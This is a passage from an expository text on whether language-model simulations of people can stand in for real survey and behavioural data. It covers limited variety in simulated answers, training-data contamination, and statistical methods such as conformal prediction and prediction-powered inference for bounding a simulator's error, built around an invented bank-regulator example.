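The two columns of averages have a correlation of exactly 1, because each extra point in reality goes with two extra points in the simulator. But the simulated level is 2.5 points too high on average, and switching from A to D raises withdrawals by 6 points in the simulator and 3 in reality. The chance of mass withdrawals after D is 0.1% in the simulator and 4% in reality, even though the simulated depositors withdraw more money on average than real ones. A bank could still use this simulator if it only wants to know which statement is the most reassuring, but the regulator could not, because it needs the chance that withdrawals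 exceed 20%.

Hewitt and colleagues (2024) compared language models' predictions with the results of survey experiments. *Nature* published a version of this work in 2026 as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. Peng and colleagues cite it and a large replication of psychology and management experiments by Cui and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models can get the direction of an effect right. They also cite Cui and colleagues' finding that models exaggerate effect sizes, as the invented simulator does.

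A correlation also depends on whether it is calculated across questions or across people. Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each person, and reported a much higher correlation for their twins than Peng and colleagues did. Nearly everyone likes holidays more than dental treatment, so a model with no information about a person can get a good correlation across questions like these without being able to predict which people dread dental treatment most.

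Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak relationship between how realistic a simulator's answers look and how accurately it predicts the effect of a policy. Choosing the model, prompt or target population with the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. The pattern held in two further experiments with 20,785 participants, one in 12 countries and the other in 27. The mismatch between realism and accuracy was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because the models inferred what people would do from what people say they think. For example, if a simulator matched surveys on how much people trust their bank today, that would be weak evidence that it could predict how many would leave their money there under a higher limit on deposit insurance.

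### Too little variety

As in the invented table, the twins' answers in the tests by Peng and colleagues varied less than people's. This was true for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was significant for 140. On average, a twin's answer differed by 0.252 of the scale from that of the person it was supposed to copy, but by only 0.175 from the answer GPT-4.1 gave without any personal information.

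Simulated people tend to give common answers too often and unusual ones too rarely, which *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls the "average persona". In one of its examples, GPT-4 played a game in which everyone picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. GPT-4 reproduced the popular human choices, 33, 50 and 66, but picked the numbers in between far less often than people do. The paper attributes the average persona to training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text and so favours common views over marginal ones.

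Hu and colleagues put more of the blame on what happens after this first stage, when developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. The two stages penalise different mistakes. Let $p$ be the distribution of answers in the training text and $q$ the model's. The first stage in effect minimises

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This penalty grows without limit if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that some people do give. The later stage in effect minimises the reverse, $D(q\,\|\,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is a target distribution that favours approved answers. An answer that the model never gives adds nothing to this sum. Suppose that 5% of people would panic at some news and the target still includes them. As the model's probability of panic falls towards zero, the first penalty becomes infinite, while the second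 rises only to about 0.05. The later training therefore does little to stop the model from leaving out the 5%.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction training. On questions where nearly everyone agrees, the training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the trained models did worse than the untrained ones. Overall, the training still helped larger models, because following instructions better raised their scores more than the loss of variety lowered them. A regulator who switches to an untrained model to get more varied simulated depositors may therefore get less accurate ones.

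Low variety can completely change a collective outcome, in either direction. Each of the 300 depositors might leave once a certain number of others have left. If these numbers run from 0 to 299, one for each depositor, the first leaves unprompted, which makes the second leave, and so on until the bank is empty. If all the simulated depositors have the average number instead, about 150, nobody leaves. But if the typical simulated depositor leaves as soon as three others do, any small scare empties the bank, whereas many customers of a real bank never hear the news or don't bother to act on it. The same language model also generates all 300 depositors' decisions, so if one misreads a sentence in the announcement, most of the others will probably misread it in the same way.

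Wu and colleagues conclude that language models have difficulty capturing the unusual behaviour at the edges of a population. This is plausible, and it means the regulator's 1.2% could be far too low. But the comparisons described here measured averages, spreads and the popularity of a few answer options. None tested whether a rare collective event happens as often in a simulator as in reality.

### Test cases already in the training data

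If a language model's training data include the result of an experiment, testing the model on that experiment may measure only how well it reproduces the published finding. Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. Testing the twins on the classic experiment alone would have made them look like good substitutes for people.

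*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers, measured how often models can identify the experiment they are taking part in. The researchers gave the studies' instructions to six recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. For bargaining games, at least half of the models recognised every study that the researchers could assess. A model that recognises an experiment can produce the textbook behaviour, even if the experiment's results were not in its training data. In a pilot review of 39 papers with older models, the rate was 50.8%. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that the problem gets worse as models improve.

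A bank regulator would learn almost nothing from testing her simulator on Silicon Valley Bank, because the collapse was front-page news and any model trained since then has probably processed hundreds of accounts of it. Prior exposure may also explain the match that Rajan and Ruaño found with the failures of 2023. Changing the bank's name may not help, since Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer which event a prompt describes even without the identifying details. Outsiders usually can't check whether a commercial model encountered an event in training. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* acknowledges that it could not determine whether its models had encountered the classic tasks during training.

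Fair test cases are therefore events after the model's training cutoff (the date of the latest text in its training data) or studies still unpublished at that date. Using the latest model leaves the fewest such events for testing. The regulator can now test a model with a cutoff in late 2023 on almost three years of bank announcements, but she has hardly any for a model with a cutoff this summer. She may do better with an older model that she can archive, even if it is less capable, because she can find out how wrong it is.

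### Simulated societies and official records

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for simulating populations over time and compares several simulations with real records. The fairest test concerns the Purchasing Managers' Index, a monthly survey in which American manufacturers report whether orders, production, employment, deliveries and stocks have improved or worsened. In the simulation, 300 invented firms answered the survey each month from November 2023 to June 2026, using only information available at the time. All 32 months fall after the language model's stated cutoff.

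The simulated index was off by 0.892 points on average, compared with 0.894 for repeating last month's figure and 0.922 for a stand-in for the market's consensus forecast. The simulation predicted the direction of change 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the consensus. These percentages are consistent with 17 and 15 correct calls in 29 months, and tossing a coin would get at least 17 right about 23% of the time. The simulation's margin over repeating last month's figure is only 0.002 points, and its margin over the consensus could easily be luck, but Zhang and colleagues credit both to the simulated survey. There is no sign of memorisation, since the error was larger before the cutoff (1.025 points from January 2022 to October 2023) than after it.

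A second simulation looks much better at first sight. Zhang and colleagues had 5,000 simulated households answer consumer confidence surveys for 75 months up to March 2026. In the United States, the result had a correlation of 0.96 with the official index and a smaller error than any of 12 statistical methods. However, the program blends each month's forecast with the previous month's official value, and in a separate test the error nearly doubled without this step. Confidence usually changes slowly, so last month's value is already a good forecast. The 12 rival methods do not include simply repeating it (although some are close to that), which was the rival that nearly tied with the simulation in the manufacturing test. For three months after the cutoff, the simulation's error was 2.74 points and the best rival's 3.53. That is encouraging, but three months are too few to show much. (The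 stated cutoff, March 2026, is also an odd date for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024.)

The third comparison is with the 2010 census in Chicago. Zhang and colleagues took the real distribution of households across 781 districts, moved 15% of the households at random, and then let a language model decide over 15 steps who would move where. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, which is 0 if two groups have the same distribution across the districts and 1 if they have no district in common. During the simulation, the index for black and white residents rose from 0.716 to 0.782, about half of the way back to the census value of 0.835. The index for Hispanic and white residents rose from 0.500 to 0.577, compared with a census value of 0.608.

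This recovery is weaker evidence than it may appear. Most households started in the right place, so much of the agreement with the map of Chicago was probably there from the beginning. Without race in the prompts, segregation between black and white residents fell instead of rising. Without the researchers' coded limits on moving, it rose past the census values, so those limits determined where the process stopped. A simple formula with the same information reached 0.839 for black and white residents, closer to the census value than the language model's result, although it produced too much segregation between Asian and white residents. The language model's training data also almost certainly included information about Chicago's segregation in 2010.

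Zhang and colleagues also report earlier results by Mou and colleagues, who simulated how opinion developed on social media during three American controversies. A language model played the 300 most influential users and a formula moved the opinions of 700 others, over seven days in steps of 12 hours. The best combination of model and formula for each controversy had a correlation with the real course of opinion of 0.72 for MeToo, 0.76 for the *Roe v. Wade* abortion ruling and 0.61 for Black Lives Matter, compared with 0.48, 0.73 and 0.45 for the best formula alone. But no single combination was best for all three, so an analyst facing a new controversy would not know which one to pick. The combination that did best for MeToo and Black Lives Matter reached only 0.43 for *Roe v. Wade*, well below the best formula alone.

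The lack of variety shows up here too. The language model gave influential users the correct stance (support, neutral or oppose) in 90% to 97% of cases, but its F1 score, which measures how well it identified the members of each category, was only 0.34 to 0.37. If this score weights the three stances equally, as is common, always choosing the majority stance would score almost 0.33. The model apparently identified very few of the people who disagreed with the majority. The first depositors to leave a bank are also a minority of this sort.

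A fourth simulation, of car sales in Germany, matched brands' real market shares to within half a percentage point. But Zhang and colleagues had adjusted the simulated shares using the real ones, and they say the result is not a forecast.

### What reviews of the field found

Few simulations of groups get even this much testing. Li and Tao say that methods for evaluating collective outcomes are less standardised than those for evaluating individual agents, partly because real histories are rarely available for comparison. American consumer confidence, for example, has only one history, so researchers can't collect more of them the way they can interview more people for a survey.

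Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Seven made no comparison with human data. The other 14 all checked the average, but only nine also checked the variance. Of those nine, seven found less variance than among people, and one did not compare its variance with real data. Of the 21 studies, nine asked about things that depend heavily on differences between people, such as tipping points, but only four of these checked both the average and the variance. Most of the researchers were careful about their conclusions, however, with 18 of the 21 studies claiming only general patterns in group behaviour.

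*The PIMMUR Principles* covers far more studies and is more critical. It checks 576 studies against six conditions: agents have different profiles; they interact with one another; they keep a memory; the prompt does not dictate the result; the model does not recognise the experiment; and the researchers use data from real societies as their reference. Only 14 studies met all six, and 91% clearly failed at least one. About half of the prompts contained instructions that fixed the outcome, such as telling agents to show confirmation bias in a study of how beliefs converge. The paper also reports repeats of five experiments without such flaws, in which the original group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

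A study can break one of the six rules and still answer its own question, so the 91% figure is less serious than it sounds. It matters more to the regulator that only 36% of the studies used real data as their reference. The rest often compared language models with theoretical models. Zhang and colleagues include a test of this kind, in which language models replaced the rules in ten classic simulations, including Schelling's. The results agreed with the original almost as closely (about 0.90 on a scale up to 1) as repeated runs of the original agreed with one another (0.91). This shows that a language model can apply Schelling's rule, but not that people choose their homes by it.

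Researchers disagree about what to do with such tools. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that simulations with language models are a promising research method. In Wu and colleagues' summary of the argument, simulations can overcome the practical obstacles to collecting data from people if researchers deal with problems such as bias and low diversity. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) doubt that language models solve the old problems of agent-based modelling and think the models may make those problems worse. Nobody can see why the model makes an agent act as it does, so researchers can't easily tell a social phenomenon from a quirk of the training data.

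Language models do carry information about people, as the comparison with 75 or 180 real respondents shows, and researchers can get more from a small survey by combining its answers with a model's output. But the errors are large and vary from one task to the next, and how realistic a simulation looks is a poor guide to them. Wu and colleagues suggest that when a simulator gets the average right but the variance wrong, researchers can report general patterns in group behavior but should be wary of exact frequencies and stories about individual agents. A claim of "at most 2%" gives an exact frequency for a rare event, where variance matters most.

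The regulator can still learn something from the 12 runs with mass withdrawals. If she finds that many of the panics began after the simulated managers contradicted themselves about the size of the losses, she has a hypothesis to check against past bank failures or test in a survey of real customers. The bank can also remove the contradiction from its own announcement without first knowing whether the risk was 1% or 6%.

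## Using real outcomes to bound the simulator's error

The regulator needs real outcomes to find out whether the risk is closer to 1% or 6%. She can run her simulator on situations whose outcomes she already knows, measure its error on each, and use those errors to judge its answer for the new bank. A scenario is any situation she can both simulate and observe, such as a survey question, an experiment or a bank's announcement. A calibration set is a collection of past scenarios with known outcomes.

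This works only if the new scenario comes from the same population as the past ones, as if it had been picked at random from all of them together. The regulator must also use the same simulator configuration throughout, because one simulator's errors are weak evidence about another's.

### How many real people a model is worth

Adding simulated answers narrows a confidence interval but doesn't reduce the simulator's error. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), Huang, Wu and Wang therefore use so few simulated answers that the interval stays wide enough to cover that error too. In their example, 40% of real students can solve a test question, compared with 60% of simulated students. By the textbook formula, six simulated answers give an interval of about 60% ± 39 points, which contains the true value but is too wide to be useful. In the sequence of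 answers they plot, the interval no longer contains 40% once it uses 18 or more answers. A thousand answers would give a narrow interval, roughly 57% to 63%, that excludes the true value.

The right number of answers depends on the size of the error, so they choose it using $m$ past questions that real people have answered. For each past question $j$, the first $k$ simulated answers give the interval

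$$\bar q_{j,k} \pm 1.96\, s_{j,k}\sqrt{\frac{C}{k}}$$

where $\bar q_{j,k}$ is their average and $s_{j,k}$ their standard deviation. The dilation factor $C$, which is 2 in the experiments, makes the interval wider than usual. An ordinary interval is only just wide enough for the sampling error, so if the simulator is wrong at all, the coverage can stay below 95% however few answers the analyst uses.

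She then counts how often the interval misses the average of the real answers. For 95% coverage, she picks the largest $k$ for which the interval misses on at most 2.5% of the past questions, both at that $k$ and at every smaller one. She generates $k$ simulated answers to the new question and reports the interval they give.

The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the real averages come from samples too. Suppose an interval lies entirely above the true value. The real sample average is below the true value about half the time, and the interval then misses it as well. The other half of the time, the sample average may happen to fall inside the interval and hide the mistake. The true miss rate can therefore be up to about twice the observed one. (For quantities other than averages, such as the median price that customers would pay, a second version of the method checks whether a confidence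 set from the real answers lies wholly inside the simulated one.)

If the past questions are a random sample, the interval for a new question contains the true value with probability at least about $95\% - \sqrt{2/m}$. With 200 past questions, the second term is 10 percentage points, so the probability is at least about 85%. The guarantee holds for any language model, because a poor one gets a smaller $k$ and therefore a wider interval.

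Huang and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, on two collections of real answers. One covers 385 questions from an American polling panel, on subjects such as politics, science and health. The other covers 412 maths questions that pupils aged 11 to 14 answered on an online learning platform. In each of 100 repetitions, they chose $k$ using 60% of the questions and checked the intervals on the rest. The miss rate was consistently near or below the target.

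Dividing the chosen $k$ by $C$ gives the number of people the model is "worth". Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call centre with a fixed staff of real people, one of whom answers each call. Someone who calls a thousand times learns what the staff think, but nothing more about anyone else. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth the most, at about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the maths questions, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. The maths prompts described each pupil only by age, gender and eligibility for free school meals, which may have made the task harder.

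These numbers make the models look better than they are. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues replaced the textbook interval with an empirical Bernstein interval, which is valid for any number of answers but much wider. If a model is worth 58 people and its answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, the Bernstein interval extends about 0.59 in each direction and covers more than half the scale. A textbook interval from four real people would be just as wide. On the maths test, a model worth 20 people gives an interval of more than 80 points on either side of a 60% success rate, which covers every possible success rate. The opinion questions were also unusually alike, because Huang and colleagues kept those closest in meaning to the average question.

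They also prove how the worth of a model depends on the size of its error. For textbook intervals with a large $C$, it is roughly

$$\frac{k}{C} \approx \frac{1.96^2}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{(p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}})^2}{p_{\text{sim}}(1-p_{\text{sim}})}$$

where $\Delta$ is the level that only about 5% of questions exceed. If every past scenario had the error from the bank example, with a simulator probability of 1.5% and a real one of 6%, the simulator would be worth 28 real cases. If the two values were the other way round, it would be worth 107. The measure punishes a simulator that makes a rare event too rare much more than one that makes it too common, which suits a safety claim.

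A regulator who knew that her simulator was worth 28 real cases would treat her 1,000 runs as 28. At the simulated rate of 1.2%, she would most likely see no occurrences in 28 runs, which gives an exact upper limit of about 10%. This is much higher than the 2% limit she got from 1,000 runs, but it is above the true rate of 6%. To support a 2% limit, a simulator has to be worth at least 149 real cases.

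### Counting past errors

An even simpler method works when the analyst knows the real values exactly. Suppose the regulator simulates 19 past announcements, predicts the share of deposits withdrawn after each, and records how far too low each prediction was. If the new announcement comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that the new error will be no larger than the largest of the 19 past errors. With 99 past announcements, the chance is at least 99%.

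In general, to be wrong with a probability of at most $\alpha$, she takes the error in position

$$\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when she sorts the $m$ past errors from smallest to largest, rounding up to a whole number. With 39 past announcements, the second-largest error is enough for 95%. With 18, the formula asks for the 19th error, which does not exist, so she can't give a 95% bound at all. This is the basic form of conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a book in 2005. It needs no assumptions about how the simulator works or how its errors are distributed.

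The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets she might have had. If hers contains no difficult cases, the bound will fail more often. With 19 past announcements, there is a 14% chance that the largest error is too small for over a tenth of new ones, since $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$. To be 95% confident that her bound works for at least 95% of new announcements, she needs 59 past announcements, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

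Conformal prediction bounds the error only against the kind of value the analyst measured. If each real value is the average of 500 survey answers, the bound applies to the average of the next 500 answers. That average is close to the average for the whole population, but the difference grows as the samples get smaller.

### When the real values are estimates

Lin, Wang and Iyengar handle this problem in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) by using the largest plausible error for every past scenario. Suppose 500 real people give an average answer of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, while simulated people give 0.30. The analyst first builds a confidence set for the true average. With the paper's settings, this set has a confidence level of 87% and runs from about 0 to 0.21. The analyst then picks the value in the set that is farthest from the simulated average.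 That value is about 0, so the worst-case error is about 0.30, compared with an observed difference of 0.20.

She repeats this for all $m$ past scenarios and sorts the worst-case errors. Let $\hat V(u)$ be the value that a share $u$ of them do not exceed. She can plot $\hat V(u)$ for every $u$ to get a quantile curve, which shows rare large errors that an average would hide. The method works with any continuous measure of error, such as total variation distance. Lin and colleagues use the squared difference in their main test.

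Some confidence sets miss the true value, so some worst-case errors are too small. The analyst compensates by reading the curve at a higher point. If the sets have an average confidence of $\bar\gamma$ and she wants a bound for a share $\tau$ of new scenarios, she reads the curve at $\bar\gamma\tau + 1 - \bar\gamma$. With 87% confidence and a target of 80%, she reads it at about 83%. Higher confidence would bring this point closer to the target but would also widen every set, so Lin and colleagues raise the confidence only as the number of real answers grows.

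The theorem has two probabilities, one for the calibration set and one for the new scenario. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the analyst has a calibration set for which every $\tau$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\Delta_{\text{new}} \le \hat V(\bar\gamma\tau + 1 - \bar\gamma)\big) \ge \tau - \varepsilon_m$$

where $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the error in a new scenario and the slack is

$$\varepsilon_m = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2m}} + \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{\bar\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3m/\delta)}{m}}$$

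With $\delta = 0.05$, $\bar\gamma = 0.9$ and 200 past scenarios, the three terms are 10.9, 0.5 and 34.1 percentage points, so the slack is about 45 points. An analyst who aims for 95% gets a guarantee of only about 50%. With 10,000 scenarios, the slack is about 7 points and the guarantee about 88%. The guarantee by Huang and colleagues loses only 10 points with 200 questions, but it covers one chosen level and averages over calibration sets. The guarantee by Lin and colleagues covers the whole curve at once and allows for an unlucky calibration set.

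A sharper version in the paper's appendix has a slack of 10.5 points with 235 scenarios, but the analyst must read the curve at a much higher point, such as 95% for a target of 80%. For targets above 89%, she would have to read past the largest error in the data. At best, it gives a bound that holds for about 79% of new scenarios. With $\bar\gamma = 0.9$, getting any bound at the 95% level requires roughly 2,000 past scenarios.

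Lin and colleagues tried the method on 235 World Values Survey questions, using data from 96,220 people in 64 countries. They simulated 200 answers per question with each of GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, and compared them with the answers of up to 500 real people. GPT-4o had the most consistent results, with GPT-5 mini close behind. Llama and Qwen made much larger errors on their worst questions. All four did better than random answers over more than 80% of the curve. These comparisons leave out the finite-sample slack, so they give no guarantee for questions outside these 235.

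GPT-4o was not better on every question. On a typical question, it and Llama were about equally accurate, and Llama was closer on some, but GPT-4o's largest advantages were much bigger than Llama's. A method without any simulated people also did well over most of the curve. It looked up the past questions closest in meaning to the new one and predicted the answers from what real people had said to those. An analyst who has a calibration set can always try this first. (On the maths questions, random answers did about as well as GPT-4o, and several models did no better than random.)

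To see how useful the guarantee is in practice, Lin and colleagues calibrated on 200 of the questions and built intervals that included the slack for the other 35. The table shows how many of the 35 intervals contained the true average, and the intervals' mean width. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so an interval of width 2 would cover all of it.

| Target | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: width | Llama 3.3: correct | Llama 3.3: width |
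|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 1.01 | 29 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 35 | 1.57 | 35 | 1.97 |
| 80%, 90% or 95% | 35 | 2.00 | 35 | 2.00 |

The method is very cautious, since GPT-4o's intervals were right 91% of the time when the target was 50%. But even those intervals covered half of the scale, and those with targets of 80% or more contained every possible answer. Collecting more real answers per question narrows the confidence sets, but it can't replace more questions. More simulated answers help even less, and the curves hardly changed when Lin and colleagues increased the number from 25 to 400.

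The survey also doesn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. The same people answered many of the questions, so the samples are not independent, and the questions weren't chosen at random from a larger population. Lin and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest defining question types in advance and calibrating separately for each, which leaves fewer scenarios for each curve.

### Correcting the simulator with a small real sample

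An analyst who can collect some real answers to the new question doesn't have to infer the simulator's error from old questions. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of real answers to correct the bias in a large set of predictions, as *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains. Broska, Howes and van Loon brought the method into sociology as the "mixed subjects design", which combines human respondents with simulated ones. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) extends this to large public surveys and argues that simulated answers can't support conclusions about a population without such a correction.

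Suppose the regulator shows a draft announcement to 400 randomly chosen customers, and 8% say they would withdraw their money. She also simulates each of these 400 people, and 14% of the simulated copies would withdraw. She simulates 100,000 other customers too, and 13% of those copies would withdraw. The simulator was 6 points too high for the people she asked, so she subtracts 6 from 13 and gets an estimate of 7%.

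She can also give the simulator less weight. Let $y_i$ be the real answer of person $i$, $f_i$ the answer of that person's simulated copy, and $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ the average over the many other copies. With a weight of $\lambda$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \lambda \bar f_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \lambda f_i)$$

If the $n$ people are a random sample, the two terms with $\lambda$ cancel on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed weight, however bad the simulator is. The weight affects only the precision. With unlimited simulated people, $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

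$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and those of their copies. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $\sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. A survey of real people alone would need $n/(1-\rho^2)$ respondents to be as precise.

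With a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, even unlimited twins would make the sample count as only $1.04n$, so 1,000 real respondents would count as about 1,040. With a correlation of 0.85, far above anything in that study, the sample would count as $3.6n$ with unlimited simulated people and $2.9n$ with ten for each real one.

A bad choice of weight can make the estimate less precise than it would be without the simulator. The regulator's 400 real answers alone give 8%, with a 95% margin of ±2.7 points. If the correlation between simulated and real answers is 0.2 and she gives the simulator full weight, she gets 7% with a margin of ±3.9 points. With the best weight, about 0.16, she gets 7.8% with a margin of ±2.6 points, nearly the same as using the real answers alone.

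Analysts can also use past surveys to decide where real answers are most valuable. *Rectification Difficulty* uses earlier pairs of human and simulated answers to predict how much variance the correction will leave for each new question. An organisation can then allocate more of its real interviews to the questions that models predict badly, without running pilot interviews first.

For the bank, the method corrects the simulator only on what the regulator can ask customers. Her survey measures what they say they would do after reading a draft. It doesn't show whether they would do it, or how they would react to other people's withdrawals on day 12.

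### One outcome per announcement

Hundreds of people answered each past survey question, so an analyst can estimate the real percentage for each one. But each bank announcement has only one outcome, so the regulator never observes the probability of that outcome.

In the earlier record of 100 announcements, six led to mass withdrawals. Each announcement may have had a 6% chance of doing so, or six banks may have been certain to lose their deposits while the other 94 were completely safe. If the regulator knows nothing else about the banks, it can't tell from the record which is true. A simulator that gives 6% for every announcement is perfect in the first case, but in the second it is off by 94 percentage points for six banks and by 6 points for the rest. The usual score for such forecasts, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.056 in both cases. Lin and colleagues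 use a similar example, with probabilities of one half, to explain why they generally need more than one real observation per scenario.

If the regulator applies their method anyway, it gives no useful bound. After one announcement without mass withdrawals, the exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of mass withdrawals runs from 0 to 97.5%. A simulator estimate of 1.2% could therefore be off by as much as 96 percentage points.

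The method by Huang and colleagues fails for another reason. It requires the observed average to fall above and below the true value about equally often. If the true probability is 6%, then 94% of the time the observed value is 0, which is too low. Their theorem then multiplies the tolerated error by more than eight, raising it from 5% to over 40% even with an unlimited calibration set.

The regulator can still bound the frequency over a whole class of announcements. Suppose 40 comparable banks have announced losses since the training cutoff of her language model, and none of them suffered mass withdrawals. If the cases are independent, the formula for an event that never happens gives a 95% upper limit of

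$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

This calculation does not use the simulator, so the limit is about 7% whether the simulator gave these banks a probability of 0.1% or 50%. Prediction-powered inference does not help either, because 40 identical outcomes contain no variation for a simulator to predict. The regulator would need 149 such cases, none with mass withdrawals, to lower the limit to 2% without the simulator.

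She can learn more from the same 40 cases by comparing the real share of deposits withdrawn after each announcement with the average share in her simulated runs. Suppose the simulator's largest underestimate was 9 points, and its average for the new bank is 8%. By the counting rule, the chance that real withdrawals exceed 17% is at most 1 in 41, or 2.4%. With 49 past announcements, the chance would be at most 2%. The 17% bound is below the 20% that defines mass withdrawals, but it depends on the simulator's accuracy, and larger past errors would have pushed it above 20%.

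The 2.4% is an average over calibration sets and over all the banks in the class, so it is not the probability for her bank, which is what she wanted. The failure rate may be higher among banks whose bound falls below 20%. With her 40 cases, she can be 95% confident that the bound's failure rate is at most 7.2%. This limit is again 7.2% because the calculation is the same as for an event that never occurred in 40 cases.

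The simulator could also help by separating risky banks from safe ones. Suppose the language model had not learned in training about any of the 100 announcements, six of which were followed by mass withdrawals. The simulator gives 70 of the banks a probability below 2%, and mass withdrawals occur at one of these 70 and at five of the other 30. The regulator's bank has a simulated probability of 1.2%, so it belongs to the first group. One case in 70 gives an upper limit of 6.6% at 95% confidence, compared with 11.5% for six in 100.

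Lin and colleagues mention such pooling as a remedy when data are scarce, but warn that it shifts the claim from individual scenarios to groups. The 6.6% is a limit on the average for banks that the simulator classifies as safe, and some of them may be much riskier. The regulator has to choose the 2% dividing line, like the class itself, before she looks at the outcomes.

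## When past errors stop being a guide

The regulator's 17% limit on withdrawals holds if her bank's announcement comes from the same population as the 40 past ones, but those 40 cases can't show whether it does. Lin and colleagues note that their quantile curves don't cover a shift in the distribution of scenarios either.

### A different mix of banks

Suppose 36 of the 40 past announcements came from banks with branches and four came from online banks, whose customers can leave within minutes. Suppose also that, in the long run, the regulator's error bound of 9 points fails for 1% of announcements by branch banks and 15% of those by online banks. If online banks make one announcement in ten, as they did in the past, the bound fails 2.4% of the time overall. If they later make 60% of announcements, it fails 9.4% of the time, even though the simulator is as accurate as before for each type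 of bank.

As with the simulator and the real world, the chance that the bound fails can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old mix and the new one. Here that distance is 50 points, so the failure rate could be as high as 52%. Comparing how common each type is in the two mixes gives a tighter limit. Online banks become six times as common and branch banks become rarer, so the failure rate can rise at most sixfold, to about 14%.

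Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed in 2019, adjusts the bound to the new mix. Each past error $e_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, equal to how common its type is in the new mix divided by how common it was in the old one. An online bank has a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and a branch bank 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. To be wrong with a probability of at most $\alpha$, the analyst takes the smallest error $v$ for which

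$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,e_i \le v} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The 40 past weights add up to 40. If the new bank is online, its own weight of 6 brings the total to 46. The past errors then make up only 40/46, or 87%, of the total weight, so the regulator can't use even the largest of them as a 95% bound for this bank. With the same proportions of each type, she would need about 114 past announcements, compared with 19 when the mix doesn't change.

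The method assumes that the errors for each type of bank stay the same and that the analyst knows the past and future mix of types. A pollster who takes a questionnaire to another country can look up the age and education of its population, but the regulator can't look up the mix of future bank announcements. Even the past mix is uncertain, because four online banks out of 40 are consistent with a long-run share anywhere from 3% to 24%, which puts their weight between about 2.5 and 21. She may also have left out a feature that affects the errors, such as whether customers share a group chat. If a type of bank never appeared in the past, its weight is infinite and the method gives no bound.

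An analyst who can run experiments can avoid guessing weights by fixing the range of situations beforehand and sampling from it at random. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, combined different rules and payoffs into a population of 883,320 strategic games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each. The measured accuracy of their simulated players therefore applies to the whole population of games, within a confidence interval, but not to games outside that population. The regulator could do the same with survey questions about invented announcements, but she can't choose at random which banks get into trouble.

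### New rules change behaviour

A new policy can make past data misleading. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

One of his examples concerns inflation. Firms that see their own prices rise can't tell at once whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. In simplified form, output differs from its trend by

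$$y = a(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and everyone expects 2%. In years with 4% inflation, output is then 1% above trend, and an economist will find a stable relationship in the data. But if the government raises inflation to 4% permanently, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears. The economist's equation was accurate in every past year because expectations had never changed.

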